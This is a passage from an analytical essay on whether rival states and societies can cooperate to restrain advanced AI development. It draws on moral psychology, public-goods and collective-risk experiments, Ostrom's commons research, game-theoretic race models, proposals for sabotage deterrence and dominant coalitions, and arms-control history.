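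These feelings worked well enough when nobody could do much to distant strangers. Today a few people might be able to kill millions with an engineered disease, and billions of drivers and meat eaters warm the climate without feeling that they have hurt anyone. Persson and Savulescu doubt that democracies can correct this, because voters have the same limits and tend to reject parties that ask them to give up a lot for foreigners or future generations. They also think moral education is too slow to be enough by itself, so they want scientists to look for drugs or genetic treatments that could make people more altruistic and just.

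Advanced AI fits only part of this diagnosis. A company that released a lethal AI would cause the harm directly, which is the kind of wrong people feel most strongly about. But each of its thousands of employees could feel that they had contributed very little and say that a rival would have done it anyway.

The proposed remedy has serious problems. The philosopher John Harris objected that such treatments could take away people's freedom to do wrong, and that better reasoning would do more good than stronger feelings. No existing drug reliably makes people more just. Even if one existed, it would need the approval of voters, who are short-sighted according to Persson and Savulescu's theory. Genetic treatments would take a generation to affect who runs governments and AI companies.

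In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell dispute the view that evolution permanently limited human concern to the tribe. If it had, they argue, it would be hard to explain why so many people came to oppose slavery, support human rights and object to cruelty to animals. They think human morality responds to circumstances. People tend to restrict their concern to their own group when they face disease, scarcity and violent outsiders. When institutions have made life safer and trade with strangers normal, people are freer to care about more of humanity, and many do.

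Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade supports Buchanan and Powell. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that the campaign cost Britain nearly 2% of its national income a year for 60 years, and that about 5,000 British people died in it. Historians disagree about the motives, but the campaign helped foreigners at great expense to Britain, which had previously been a leading slave trader for well over a century.

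If concern for others widens when people feel safe, it can also shrink when they feel threatened. American politicians often describe AI as a race against China, which encourages Americans to see the Chinese as dangerous outsiders, even though joint restraint would require some concern for them. Future people are also harder to sympathise with than the victims of slavery, who could rebel, testify and publish their life stories.

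### A game with players who come later

In *Cooperating with the future* (2014), Hauser, Rand and colleagues tested whether people would make sacrifices for strangers who could never repay them. They put participants into groups of five, called generations. The first generation received a pool of 100 units, each worth money, and each member could take up to 20. If the group took no more than 50 in total, the pool refilled for the next generation. If it took more, every later generation got nothing. After each generation there was an 80% chance that another would follow.

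When people decided individually, 68% of them took no more than their fair share of 10 units, but in most groups a minority of greedy players depleted the pool. Of the 18 games that reached a second generation, only four still had a full pool. Two had one in the third generation, and none did in the fourth.

The researchers then ran 20 new games in which each member voted on how much everyone should take, and all five received the median amount (the middle vote when ranked by size). All 20 pools survived in every generation.

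A rough calculation shows why. Suppose every cooperator takes 10 units and every defector takes 20. When people decide individually, one defector ruins the pool, so all five must cooperate. If each person has a 68% chance of cooperating, all five do so only about 15% of the time. Under median voting, three cooperators are enough, and a group has at least three about 81% of the time.

However, a pool with an 81% chance of surviving each generation would have only about a one in three chance of lasting five, so this advantage can't fully explain the result. People also cooperated more under voting, when 88% of them did so. Many people are "conditional cooperators", who will make a sacrifice if others do too, and the vote assured them that nobody in their group could take more than they did. With 88% cooperating, a group would have a cooperative majority about 99% of the time.

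The pools did much worse when the median vote bound only three players and the other two could take whatever they liked. In simulations that drew on the players' actual choices, 84% of pools lasted 15 generations when the vote bound everyone, compared with 1.5% when it bound only three. This is a bad sign for an AI agreement that leaves out a major developer.

The players knew exactly how much they could safely take, but nobody knows the equivalent limit for AI. In a later experiment, Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023, *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*) told some players only that the limit was between 30 and 50 units, when it was 40. These groups preserved the pool 85% of the time with voting and 23% without it. The experiment was small, with ten pools in each condition, and no player could earn more than a dollar from the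 pool. People might vote differently if preserving the pool threatened their job or their country's security.

Real voters also choose politicians far more often than policies, and Balmford and colleagues cite an experiment in which elected representatives made cooperation worse. Some countries have tried to give future people a representative, but future people cannot vote to save such an office when present politicians find it inconvenient. In 2001 Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations, who could comment on bills and ask for time to study them, but it let the post lapse after one five-year term. Wales has had a similar commissioner since 2016, who can advise and criticise public bodies but not overrule them.

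### What people say they would give

Like the laboratory games, a large survey suggests that most people are willing to give up something for others. In 2021 and 2022, Peter Andre, Teodora Boneva, Felix Chopra and Armin Falk surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries that contain 92% of the world's population. 69% said they would give 1% of their income every month to fight global warming, and 89% wanted their government to do more. People in every country underestimated how many others in their country would give 1%. The average guess was 43%, as Our World in Data's *More people care about climate change than you think* (2024) notes.

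In an interview with Evans (2024), *Why global support for climate action is ‘systematically underestimated’*, the four economists explained why underestimating other people's support could do harm. Someone who would pay if most others did, but who thinks only 43% would, keeps their money. When their neighbours do the same, everyone sees how little is happening and concludes that nobody cares. According to Our World in Data, one study found that decision-makers in the United States and China also underestimated public support for climate action.

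The survey is weaker evidence of compassion than it looks, because many of the people most willing to contribute were probably thinking of their own homes and families. The share willing to contribute was 62% in the richest fifth of countries and higher in poorer, hotter places that climate change threatens more. It was 83% in Bangladesh, compared with 48% in Britain and the United States.

People are also much more likely to say they would give than to give. *Correcting climate 'misperceptions' may not boost climate action* (Milligan, 2026) describes surveys by Kevin Tiede and colleagues of more than 5,000 people in Germany and the United States. In one survey, 37% said they were willing to donate 1% of their household income to the environmental charity WWF, but only 4% did so when the researchers gave them the chance. Participants slightly underestimated how many others were willing to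 donate and greatly overestimated how many had donated, guessing 23%.

| What the researchers measured | True share | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Would give 1% of income for the climate (125 countries) | 69% | 43% |
| Said they would give 1% of household income to WWF | 37% | 34% |
| Gave it | 4% | 23% |

Tiede's team found that people guess too close to the middle when estimating how common many kinds of behaviour are. The low guesses in the global survey may therefore reflect the difficulty of estimating large percentages more than cynicism.

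Correcting these guesses probably helps a little, but mostly with what people say, and it is unclear whether it changes what they do. In *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change*, Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2024) asked thousands of US adults to divide $450 between themselves and a climate charity, and carried out the choices of a randomly selected few. Telling people that 79% of Americans think the country should try to fight global warming raised the average donation by $16, or about 6%. But when Tiede's team told people that 68% were willing to give, more of them said they would donate, but the number who actually donated did not rise. The University of Exeter's *Learning about public consensus on climate change does little to boost people’s support for action* describes another study, in which people who learned about the broad public support thought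 climate policies more feasible, but the effect had worn off two weeks later.

A donation may be the wrong test, because donors know that most other people won't contribute. A law requires everyone to contribute, like the binding vote in Hauser's game. In 2021 Swiss voters narrowly rejected a law that would have raised charges on fuel and flights. Two years later 59% approved a net-zero emissions target, which the government planned to pursue mainly through subsidies. People may therefore accept much more through politics than they would volunteer, though they still prefer policies that don't charge them directly.

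Restraining AI would burden most voters less than climate policy does, and less visibly, at least at first. They would go without products they have never used, while AI companies and their investors would lose money immediately. Ordinary people would therefore need less compassion to support restraint than to support a carbon tax, though they might later be giving up something much more valuable.

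### Compassion as a reason to hurry

Anyone who cares about the tens of millions of people who die each year, mostly from disease, has a reason to want safe superintelligence soon. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease considering risky surgery. The patient might sensibly wait for a better surgeon, but could die while waiting.

His 2026 paper takes a person-affecting view, counting only the interests of people who already exist. He asks how long they should wait to launch AI if safety research reduces the risk over time. He concludes that they should usually launch at once if the initial risk is low and wait if it is higher, though in most cases for less than ten years. The longest useful delays come when safety research is fairly slow. If it is fast, a short wait is enough, and if it is very slow, waiting does little to reduce the risk.

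Bostrom also expects the timing of a pause to matter. Once researchers have a system that is ready to become superintelligent, they can test it directly and use it in their work, so he assumes that safety would improve very quickly for some months and then more slowly. On that assumption, the best plan is often to develop the system quickly and pause just before using it fully, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A society would then have to stop when the benefits were closest and the pressure to continue was probably greatest. Bostrom accepts that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good.

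How long to delay launching advanced AI also depends on who is choosing. Bostrom argues that old, sick and poor people should prefer an earlier launch than young and comfortable people, because they have less to lose and more to gain. A government that gives extra weight to the worst off, as many people think it should, therefore has a reason to move faster. This is uncomfortable for campaigners who want a long pause, because many of them are healthy and live in rich countries. But new medicines often take years to reach the poor, and an earlier launch wouldn't help people who still died before a cure reached them.

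Many people reject the whole approach. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom calls the accelerationism he finds in the paper abhorrent in present circumstances. At 58, he has much to gain from a cure for ageing, but he is more worried that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

Carlsmith objects mainly to leaving out future generations, which he calls "a morally glaring omission" when the whole future of humanity is at risk. He expects a wise and compassionate civilisation to give them a lot of weight. A smaller yearly reduction in risk would then be enough to justify waiting, as the break-even figures showed. Bostrom deliberately limited the paper to existing people, and in a forum version he warns that deciding on the best timing overall would require considering other important factors.

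Carlsmith also questions Bostrom's account of what people alive today want. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler has argued that most of us would find our lives much emptier if we learned that humanity would die out soon after our deaths, even if we died peacefully in old age. If he is right, life expectancy is a poor measure of people's interests, because they also want their children, their countries and the things they have worked on to outlast them. Caring about the future in this way does not require the impartial concern that Persson and Savulescu thought humans lacked.

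### Patience that belongs to a civilisation

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord suggests judging humanity as a single person with virtues and vices. He thinks it resembles an adolescent who is strong enough to get into serious trouble but not wise enough to avoid it. Ignoring risks to its whole future shows a lack of prudence, and putting the present generation far above later ones shows a lack of patience. A civilisation that knows its future matters but fails to protect it lacks self-discipline. Ord estimates that humanity spends more on ice cream every year than on making sure that its new technologies don't destroy it.

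These "civilisational virtues" are useful because a society can have them even if many of its members don't. Nearly a third of the players in Hauser's first games were greedy, and their groups behaved recklessly. But groups of similar people behaved very patiently once they had a good voting rule. So even if Persson and Savulescu are right about human nature, they may be wrong that people must change before societies can act well.

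But comparing humanity to a single patient person obscures the conflict that Bostrom describes, because it suggests that the people who wait are also the people who gain. Someone who saves for retirement will enjoy the money later, but if humanity delays superintelligence for ten years, hundreds of millions of people will die before they can benefit, and nobody can compensate them.

Medical progress could reduce the conflict. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that, even without superintelligence, age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years. They might then reasonably wait 50 years to launch it, because the wait would expose them to no more risk of death than ten years does now. Carlsmith also thinks the case for delay is stronger if weaker AI tools can make life safer in the meantime. Neither expects this to be easy, and Bostrom thinks large falls in death rates would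 take time because treatments need clinical trials and are hard to deliver worldwide. Still, a government that wanted old and sick people to accept a long delay could spend heavily on using existing AI to treat the diseases that are killing them.

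## Cooperating when each party can gain by holding out

A government can notice a danger, reason well about it and care about the people at risk, yet still add to the danger because it expects a rival to go ahead anyway. Structural pessimism is the view that incentives prevent cooperation even among sensible, decent people. This view is harder to answer than claims that people panic or care too little, because more education and compassion would not change the incentives.

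### From pastures to arms races

The ecologist Garrett Hardin gave the best-known version in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). He imagined a pasture open to everyone. A herder who adds an animal keeps all the profit from it but bears only a small part of the damage from overgrazing, so every herder keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined. Hardin thought appeals to conscience would fail, because they restrain only conscientious people and leave more grass for the others. He wanted "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", such as laws and taxes.

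The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups usually fail to pursue their common interests unless they can force individual members to contribute or reward them for it. Each member gets a tiny share of the benefit, and nobody notices who shirks. Small groups do better, partly because one member may gain enough to act alone. Olson's theory has mixed implications for AI. The billions of people who would benefit from safer AI would find it hard to organise, while a handful of companies with a lot to lose can easily pay lobbyists. But only a few companies and governments would have to hold back, and Olson thought groups that small could cooperate.

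No authority can force powerful states to cooperate the way a government can force herders to. A state that arms itself only for protection still frightens its neighbours, who arm in response. International relations scholars call this the security dilemma. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that AI could make it unusually severe. A rival's AI is harder to measure than its missiles, so two states might both expect to win a war, or each might fear that the other was about to gain a permanent lead.

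The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander extended the argument to nearly all of society in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), naming the problem after Moloch, a god to whom people sacrificed their children. One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste reduces every farm's income by $1, so nobody earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month. If every farm runs one, each earns $700. A farmer who switches his off then earns $999 while the others earn $699, so others copy him and the lake fills with waste again.

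Alexander concluded that only something outside the competition, with the power to overrule everyone in it, could reliably end such traps. He hoped a superintelligence that shared human values would do this. Structural pessimism can therefore be a reason to build superintelligence as well as a reason to think nobody can stop others from building it.

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) describes a "semi-anarchic default condition" in which states have limited power to stop individuals from doing terrible things, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation if they could. He suggests that if technology keeps advancing in such a world, some invention will probably make devastation almost certain. His possible remedies are much more effective policing, which might require constant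 surveillance of everyone, and much stronger global governance, though he recognises that both could be abused.

These arguments explain how cooperation can fail, but they are much less useful for judging how often it does. Alexander's farmers need only a rule that fines a farmer more than the $299 gained by cheating. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career studying whether people could make and enforce such rules without waiting for a government to do it.

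### Commons that people kept

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom described communities that had shared pastures, forests, water and fisheries for generations, sometimes centuries, without ruining them. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the shared alpine pasture than they could feed through the winter. Officials could check this easily, and the rule kept people from filling the pasture with animals bought for the summer.

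Fishers in Alanya, Turkey, had fought over the best places to fish. In the 1970s they began to list the places, draw lots each September and move along by one place every day, so everyone got a turn at the good ones. They hardly needed inspectors. A fisher who arrived at a good place on his day would find anyone who had taken it out of turn, and the others would back him up because they would want the same help on their own good days.

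Ostrom also studied communities that failed, and identified eight conditions that the lasting ones tended to meet. The table compares these conditions with those of an agreement between rival states to restrain AI.

| Condition in lasting commons | Rival states restraining AI |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on who may use the resource | Partly met, since few firms can make advanced chips, though algorithms spread |
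| Rules that suit local conditions and share burdens fairly | Disputed, since the leader gives up more than the others |
| Users help to make the rules | Possible among a few states |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | Possible for data centres, much harder for algorithms |
| Penalties start small and grow with repeated offences | Poor, since one serious violation might be decisive |
| Cheap, quick ways to settle disputes | Poor, since no court can compel a great power |
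| Higher authorities let users govern themselves | Not applicable, since states have no higher authority |
| Larger systems build on smaller ones | Possible, with national regulators under a treaty |

Ostrom's cases show that people can sometimes escape a commons problem without a government imposing a solution. But she limited her study to resources that each lay within one country and were used by between 50 and 15,000 people. Her villagers expected their grandchildren to share the same pasture, and a villager who cheated could gain a few extra cows but not control of the village. A government might hope that superintelligence would let it dominate its rivals permanently, in which case it would have little reason to worry about its reputation afterwards.

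Punishing defectors is also difficult. Irwin, in *Implications for climate-change policy of research on cooperation in social dilemmas*, advises letting cooperators punish defectors without withdrawing their own cooperation. The obvious way to punish a rival that secretly resumes AI development is to resume it too, but this endangers everyone, including the punishing state. An AI agreement would need some other penalty, such as cutting off the violator's supply of chips.

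### Grace's race, worked through

People often describe AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In an essay for AI Impacts, Katja Grace used a simple game to show that whether this description fits depends on how dangerous AI is.

Two players each have 10 units of value and choose whether to build. Building costs 1 unit. If only one player builds, it takes the other's 10. But if anyone builds, there is a probability *p* that everything is destroyed and both players lose their 10. Under these rules, the average payoffs to the first player are:

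| | The other abstains | The other builds |
|---|---|---|
| First player builds | 9 − 20*p* | −1 − 10*p* |
| First player abstains | 0 | −10 |

Grace worked out only the case where *p* is 0.5, but the other cases follow from her payoffs. If the other player abstains, building is the better choice when 9 − 20*p* is more than 0, or *p* is below 0.45. If the other player builds, building too is better when −1 − 10*p* is more than −10, or *p* is below 0.9.

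Below 0.45, each player does better by racing, whatever the other does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above 0.9, each always does better by abstaining, so nobody needs a treaty. Between those values, each player does better by matching the other's choice. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag together, but each may leave to chase a hare if he doubts the others will stay.

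In a stag hunt, the right choice depends on trust. If *q* is the probability that the other player abstains, abstaining pays on average when

$$q > \frac{0.9}{p} - 1$$

A player needs to be 80% confident that the other will abstain when *p* = 0.5, but only about 29% confident when *p* = 0.7. Two people who agree on how trustworthy China is can therefore disagree about racing because one thinks AI is more dangerous.

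Grace stressed that her numbers were made up. One that matters a great deal is the loss from extinction, which she set equal to the loss from a rival taking everything. If extinction instead counts as a loss of 100 units and the rest of the game stays the same, the trust needed becomes (9 − 10*p*)/(100*p*).

| Chance that building destroys everything | Trust needed if extinction costs 10 | Trust needed if extinction costs 100 |
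|---|---|---|
| 10% | Racing always pays | 80% |
| 20% | Racing always pays | 35% |
| 30% | Racing always pays | 20% |
| 50% | 80% | 8% |
| 70% | 29% | 3% |

The prisoner's dilemma now ends at a risk of about 8%, within the 5 to 10% that the median researcher in Grace's survey gave for human extinction. So a player who thinks extinction is much worse than defeat can have good reason to abstain even at fairly low risk, if it trusts the other player enough. But the upper limit stays at 0.9, because a player whose opponent is determined to race faces the danger whether or not it races too.

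Carlsmith gives the example of a country that thinks the risk of extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is rushing, the country has a strong reason to rush too. But if the rival is holding back, rushing raises the risk of extinction by 40 percentage points in exchange for a better chance of running the world.

Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how bad the rival's victory would be. Suppose a world run by the country itself is worth 1, extinction is worth 0, and a world run by its rival is worth *v*. Suppose also that a world in which neither rushes is worth the average of the two victories. Rushing is then worth 0.5 and holding back is worth 0.9 × (1 + *v*)/2, so holding back is better if *v* is more than about 0.11. An American official could therefore think a Chinese-led future only a fifth as good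 as an American-led one and still want to hold back if China did, but an official who thought it as bad as extinction would rush.

Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that, like Cold Warriors who said "better dead than Red", officials could accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

### Distrust, denial and more players

Carlsmith points out that pessimism about cooperation can be self-fulfilling. A country that expects its rival to race will race too, and the rival will take this as proof that it was right to race. In Grace's original game with *p* at 0.5, two players who each think the other is 70% likely to abstain will both build, even though both would prefer that neither did.

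This may already be a problem between the United States and China. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, at least judging by what it says and does in public. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says the story of such a race comes almost entirely from people and organisations associated with the United States. Public behaviour is limited evidence about a secretive government. But if Rendall and colleagues are right, American leaders who talk and spend as if China were racing could persuade it to start.

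Grace adds that if, as the familiar excuse goes, the United States would slow down but can't because China would press ahead, then China could propose a mutual slowdown and expect the United States to agree.

Trust doesn't help if one player thinks the danger is imaginary. Carlsmith notes that such a player will race whatever anyone else does, and would not even want an agreement for everyone to slow down. In Grace's game, a worried player who puts *p* at 0.7 and faces an opponent sure to race expects to lose 8 units by building and 10 by abstaining, so it should build something it thinks will probably kill everyone. This makes shared evidence about the risk at least as important as goodwill.

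The result depends on two builders being no more dangerous than one. Carlsmith observes that if each project could fail in its own way, joining a race would add to the risk, so abstaining might be better even if the other player races. A worried player may also have better options than building or doing nothing. Grace built a second model in which players divide their effort between speed and safety, and half of one player's safety work also benefits the other.

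Grace tried numbers that seemed to favour racing. She assumed that unaligned AI had only a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future, and that the opponent was putting everything into speed. In the model, the best choice was still to put everything into safety and let the opponent win, because making the likely winner safer was worth more than a chance of coming first. Grace admitted that the model was probably not very good. The result also relies on the opponent being willing to use the safety work, and a player that denies the danger might not.

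More players make a race harder to stop. If five developers each have an independent 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all five do is only 59%. In an earlier model, *Racing to the Precipice*, Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman found that adding teams or increasing the hostility between them could raise the danger. Teams that knew each other's capabilities could also be more dangerous than teams that didn't, because teams that know the race is close have more reason to skimp on safety. Openness about capabilities may therefore increase the danger unless the players have also agreed to limit them.

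### Students facing a shared loss

These games assume that players calculate correctly. Economists and biologists have tested real people in a "collective-risk" game, in which a group has to raise enough money to prevent a loss to everyone.

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues put students into groups of six and gave each student €40. Over ten rounds, each student could contribute €0, €2 or €4 per round to a shared fund. If the fund reached €120 by the end, everyone kept the money they had left; otherwise, they faced a known chance of losing all of it. Players could see one another's contributions but could not talk.

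| Chance of loss if the group missed the target | Groups that reached it | Money each kept after a fair share | Average kept if nobody gave anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 | €20 | €4 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 | €20 | €20 |
| 10% | 0 of 10 | €20 | €36 |

Popular Science (2008) reported the study as a forecast that humans had a fifty-fifty chance of cooperating on the climate. Groups had those odds only in the condition where failure was almost sure to ruin everyone. In the other two conditions, nearly every group failed.

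But the last two columns, which follow from the rules, make the students look less foolish. When the chance of loss was 10%, a group did better on average by giving nothing, and when it was 50%, it did equally well either way. Only the 90% condition clearly tested whether people would cooperate when doing so left them better off, and half the groups cooperated without any discussion.

In this game, prevention took half of everyone's money, so it was worthwhile only if the risk was above 50%. If restraining AI meant giving up 3% of income, it would be worthwhile at any risk above 3% that restraint could remove. Some people might therefore act on a 10% risk from AI.

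Disagreement about the risk is a larger problem, and the students didn't face it because they all knew the odds. If three members of a group had thought the loss nearly certain and the other three had thought it very unlikely, the worried three could have reached €120 alone only by giving away all their money. With AI, worried countries could not compensate for the others at all, because one country's extra caution doesn't make another country's dangerous system safe.

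### When nobody knows where the edge is

The students in Milinski's experiment also knew exactly how much they had to raise. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested what happens when people don't know the amount. They divided 400 students in Germany into groups of ten. Each student could buy ten cheap chips at €0.10 and ten expensive ones at €1. Every chip bought paid each group member €0.05. If the group bought too few, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

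In the basic version, the group needed 150 chips, and a fair share was 15, which cost €6. If the other nine students bought theirs, a student who bought none would save €6 and lose €15. A student therefore had no financial reason to cheat if everyone else contributed. Barrett had written of such a case, in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, that "nature herself enforces an agreement".

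In another version, the number of chips needed was equally likely to be anything from 100 to 200. Within that range, each extra chip cut the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. An expensive chip cost €1 but was worth only 20 cents to the student who bought it, 15 cents from the lower risk and 5 cents from the ordinary payment. It was worth €2 to the whole group. The uncertainty turned a game in which everyone wanted to do their part into a prisoner's dilemma.

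The students behaved much as this reasoning predicts. Eight of the ten groups that knew both the target and the size of the loss avoided catastrophe. So did all ten groups that knew the target but not the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20. When the target was uncertain, all 20 groups suffered catastrophe. Sixteen of them had bought fewer than 100 chips, which made catastrophe certain, and the other four had at most a one in five chance of avoiding it.

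Uncertainty about the target also made students less likely to keep their pledges. When the target was known, 98% of students bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, compared with 18% when only the target was uncertain. Groups facing an uncertain target proposed higher targets, averaging 166 chips, but then bought about 77.

A slightly better estimate of the target doesn't seem to help much. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg narrowed the range of possible targets in steps. No group avoided catastrophe when the target lay between 140 and 160, and only four in ten did when it lay between 145 and 155.

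Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested something closer to a warning shot. Their Australian groups of six started with a target that could be anywhere from $0 to $240, and some groups learned a narrower range halfway through the game. Narrowing the range to $84 to $156 didn't help, while narrowing it to $108 to $132 helped but not reliably, perhaps because the groups had already fallen too far behind.

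### What this means for a disputed danger

People are unsure how large the loss from AI could be and where the danger begins. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law already obliges states to act despite scientific uncertainty about the threat. Even if courts agreed, a legal duty wouldn't give any state much confidence that its rivals would comply.

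The experiments suggest that negotiators can cooperate despite uncertainty about how bad an AI catastrophe would be, but will struggle to cooperate when they are uncertain which system would cause it. Nobody is close to knowing, even to within 10%, how capable an AI must be before people can no longer control it. A developer can therefore always reasonably hope that its next model will be safe and that the one after will be the dangerous one. If governments behave like the students, they will announce ambitious goals, pledge too little and do less than they pledged, much as they have on climate change.

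The parallel has limits. The players were mostly students risking small sums in a game lasting about an hour. They also had no prize to win by cheating, whereas a state that builds superintelligence first might gain enormous power, so the real problem is probably harder. But far fewer parties need to agree. *A bargaining experiment on heterogeneity and side deals in climate negotiations* (Gosnell and Tavoni, 2017) describes growing interest in climate agreements that a small group of countries starts and others can join later. With AI, the first group could be just the United States and China.

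Talking also helps more than these results suggest. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment in which three poor players had to pay the maximum for three rounds while three rich players paid nothing. Groups that could not communicate usually stayed in this pattern, but when players could make pledges, the rich offered to make up the difference and the poor believed them. However, *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that communication did not sway genuine free riders.

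Binding rules may matter more than certainty about the limit. In the experiment by Balmford and colleagues, groups with binding votes usually preserved their pool without knowing the exact limit, whereas Barrett and Dannenberg's students could only make promises. Members of an AI agreement don't have to wait for scientists to find the danger point if they can agree on a limit, such as a cap on computing power, and have a selfish reason to obey it.

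Barrett and Dannenberg suggest how to give countries a reason to join a treaty rather than hold out. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries outside it, so a country that refused to join lost more than it gained. Each country then wanted to join if the others did, whatever it thought about ozone. The members of an AI treaty could likewise sell advanced chips only to one another.

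Threatening to cut off access to chips would work well against a country that has to import them, but less well against China, which already faces American restrictions on the most advanced chips and is trying to make its own. Offering China better chips as a reward for joining might work better than the threat. Chip access will also become less effective as leverage as algorithms improve and dangerous AI needs fewer chips.

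### Threatening sabotage

Other strategies depend less on trust. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose relying on fear of sabotage. They expect that if one state seemed close to using AI to dominate the world, its rivals would spy on the project, hack it and, as a last resort, bomb the buildings that housed it. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that expected rivals to wreck its project would have much less reason to start one.

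One attraction is that the threat could restrain even a leader who thinks AI is perfectly safe, because that leader only has to take the rival's hackers and missiles seriously. Carlsmith also considers it a serious advantage that such a regime could emerge from existing rivalries without anyone designing it.

But sabotage would have to succeed very often to deter building. Grace's game can be extended to include a chance that the abstaining player stops the builder, who then loses only the 1 unit spent on building. A builder who thinks the risk of destruction is 10% would still be better off building unless sabotage succeeded more than 87.5% of the time. At a 30% risk, the threshold is 75%. Retaliation that hurt the builder in other ways would lower these thresholds, but would also make a war more likely.

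Carlsmith thinks a regime based on sabotage would be dangerously unstable, partly because it breaks down if countries learn to defend their projects. Rendall and colleagues add that cyberattacks might not be enough, and that it is hard to imagine either China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. Politicians may well dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late, so the threat of attack could be too weak for years. If a rival's AI then began visibly improving itself, they might suddenly take the danger seriously enough to risk nuclear war.

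Carlsmith suggests that countries could back up a treaty by putting approved data centres where others could destroy them if the agreement collapsed. Each side would then lose less if it trusted the other and was wrong. They would still need verification to check that no one was hiding other data centres.

### Relying on a dominant coalition

Another approach is for one group of countries to get far enough ahead to set the rules. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposed an "entente" in which democracies would secure a lead in AI, limit their adversaries' access to chips, and offer the benefits of AI to countries that joined them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States should race to build a healthy lead and then use part of it to work on safety. In his view, the lead would also allow it to negotiate an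 international safety regime.

A coalition that imposed restraint on China would not have to disclose anything to China, so it would avoid a problem that Carlsmith considers serious for treaties between rivals. Under a treaty, someone has to judge when the next stage of AI development is safe enough to begin. If an American company had to prove that its work was safe to an international body that included Chinese staff, the United States would expect the company's secrets to reach Beijing, where a hidden project might use them. Rivals may therefore find it easier to agree to stop development than to agree on how to resume it.

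Rendall and colleagues find several weak points in Aschenbrenner's plan. It seems to assume that China would let the United States reach superintelligence without starting a war to prevent it, and that the Chinese government would then give in to pressure or be overthrown without unacceptable harm. It also assumes that American leaders would use their lead for safety, though the current administration has shown little concern about alignment. A monopoly on superintelligence could also help a would-be dictator inside the United States. If the leading country built a misaligned system, its lead would not protect anyone.

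The lead might also be too short. A country that spends two years racing to get six months ahead has six months to solve whatever safety problems remain, and has probably made its rivals race harder. Carlsmith's concern about concentrated power applies especially here, even if the coalition consists of democracies, because the coalition would need overwhelming military strength to impose its rules on a great power.

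Amodei's version is less confrontational because it offers rewards for joining. But it would require at least as much trust from China as a treaty between equals would, because China would have to believe that a coalition with superintelligence would keep its promises when nobody could force it to.

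## What arms control shows

Rivals have sometimes agreed to limit weapons they each wanted, even though they didn't trust each other and no higher authority could enforce the deal. In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy said that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear-armed countries. Today nine countries have nuclear weapons. But since February 2026 no treaty has limited the arsenals of the United States and Russia, which hold most of the world's nuclear weapons.

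### How an arms agreement works

An arms agreement usually begins with a shared fear, perhaps of a war neither side could win, a ruinously expensive arms race, or a third country getting the weapon. The two sides then need a bargain that each prefers to carrying on as before. Each also needs a way to verify that the other is complying, and a response if the other cheats. They have to renew or adapt the agreement as technology and politics change, or it decays.

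States deter cheating on arms control agreements mostly by threatening to do the same. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) explains that a state that breaks an agreement can expect others to develop the weapon too. The threat deters cheating only if the others would find out in time to catch up.

Rival governments don't need the same motives to agree on arms control. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) distinguishes between the aims of disarmament, a more stable balance, and an advantage over the rival. He argues that American governments have usually pursued several of these aims at once, as Richard Nixon's did when it negotiated limits on missile defences in 1972. Treaties are therefore poor evidence of goodwill, but rivals can cooperate without much of it.

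### Why states refuse inspectors

The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016. Rivals who cut their forces in step could keep the same balance of power for much less money, yet arms control agreements are rare. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other would cheat. A state could remove its rival's fear by letting inspectors look wherever they liked, but *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states refuse because an inspector who can confirm that a base holds no banned weapons can also learn how to attack it.

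In their model, one state could arm in secret and another offers it concessions not to. The second state withdraws the concessions if it catches the first cheating. Ignoring the small discount on later payoffs, their condition for deterring secret cheating can be rearranged as

$$\tau \geq \frac{(\lambda G - k)/S - \lambda}{1 - \lambda}$$

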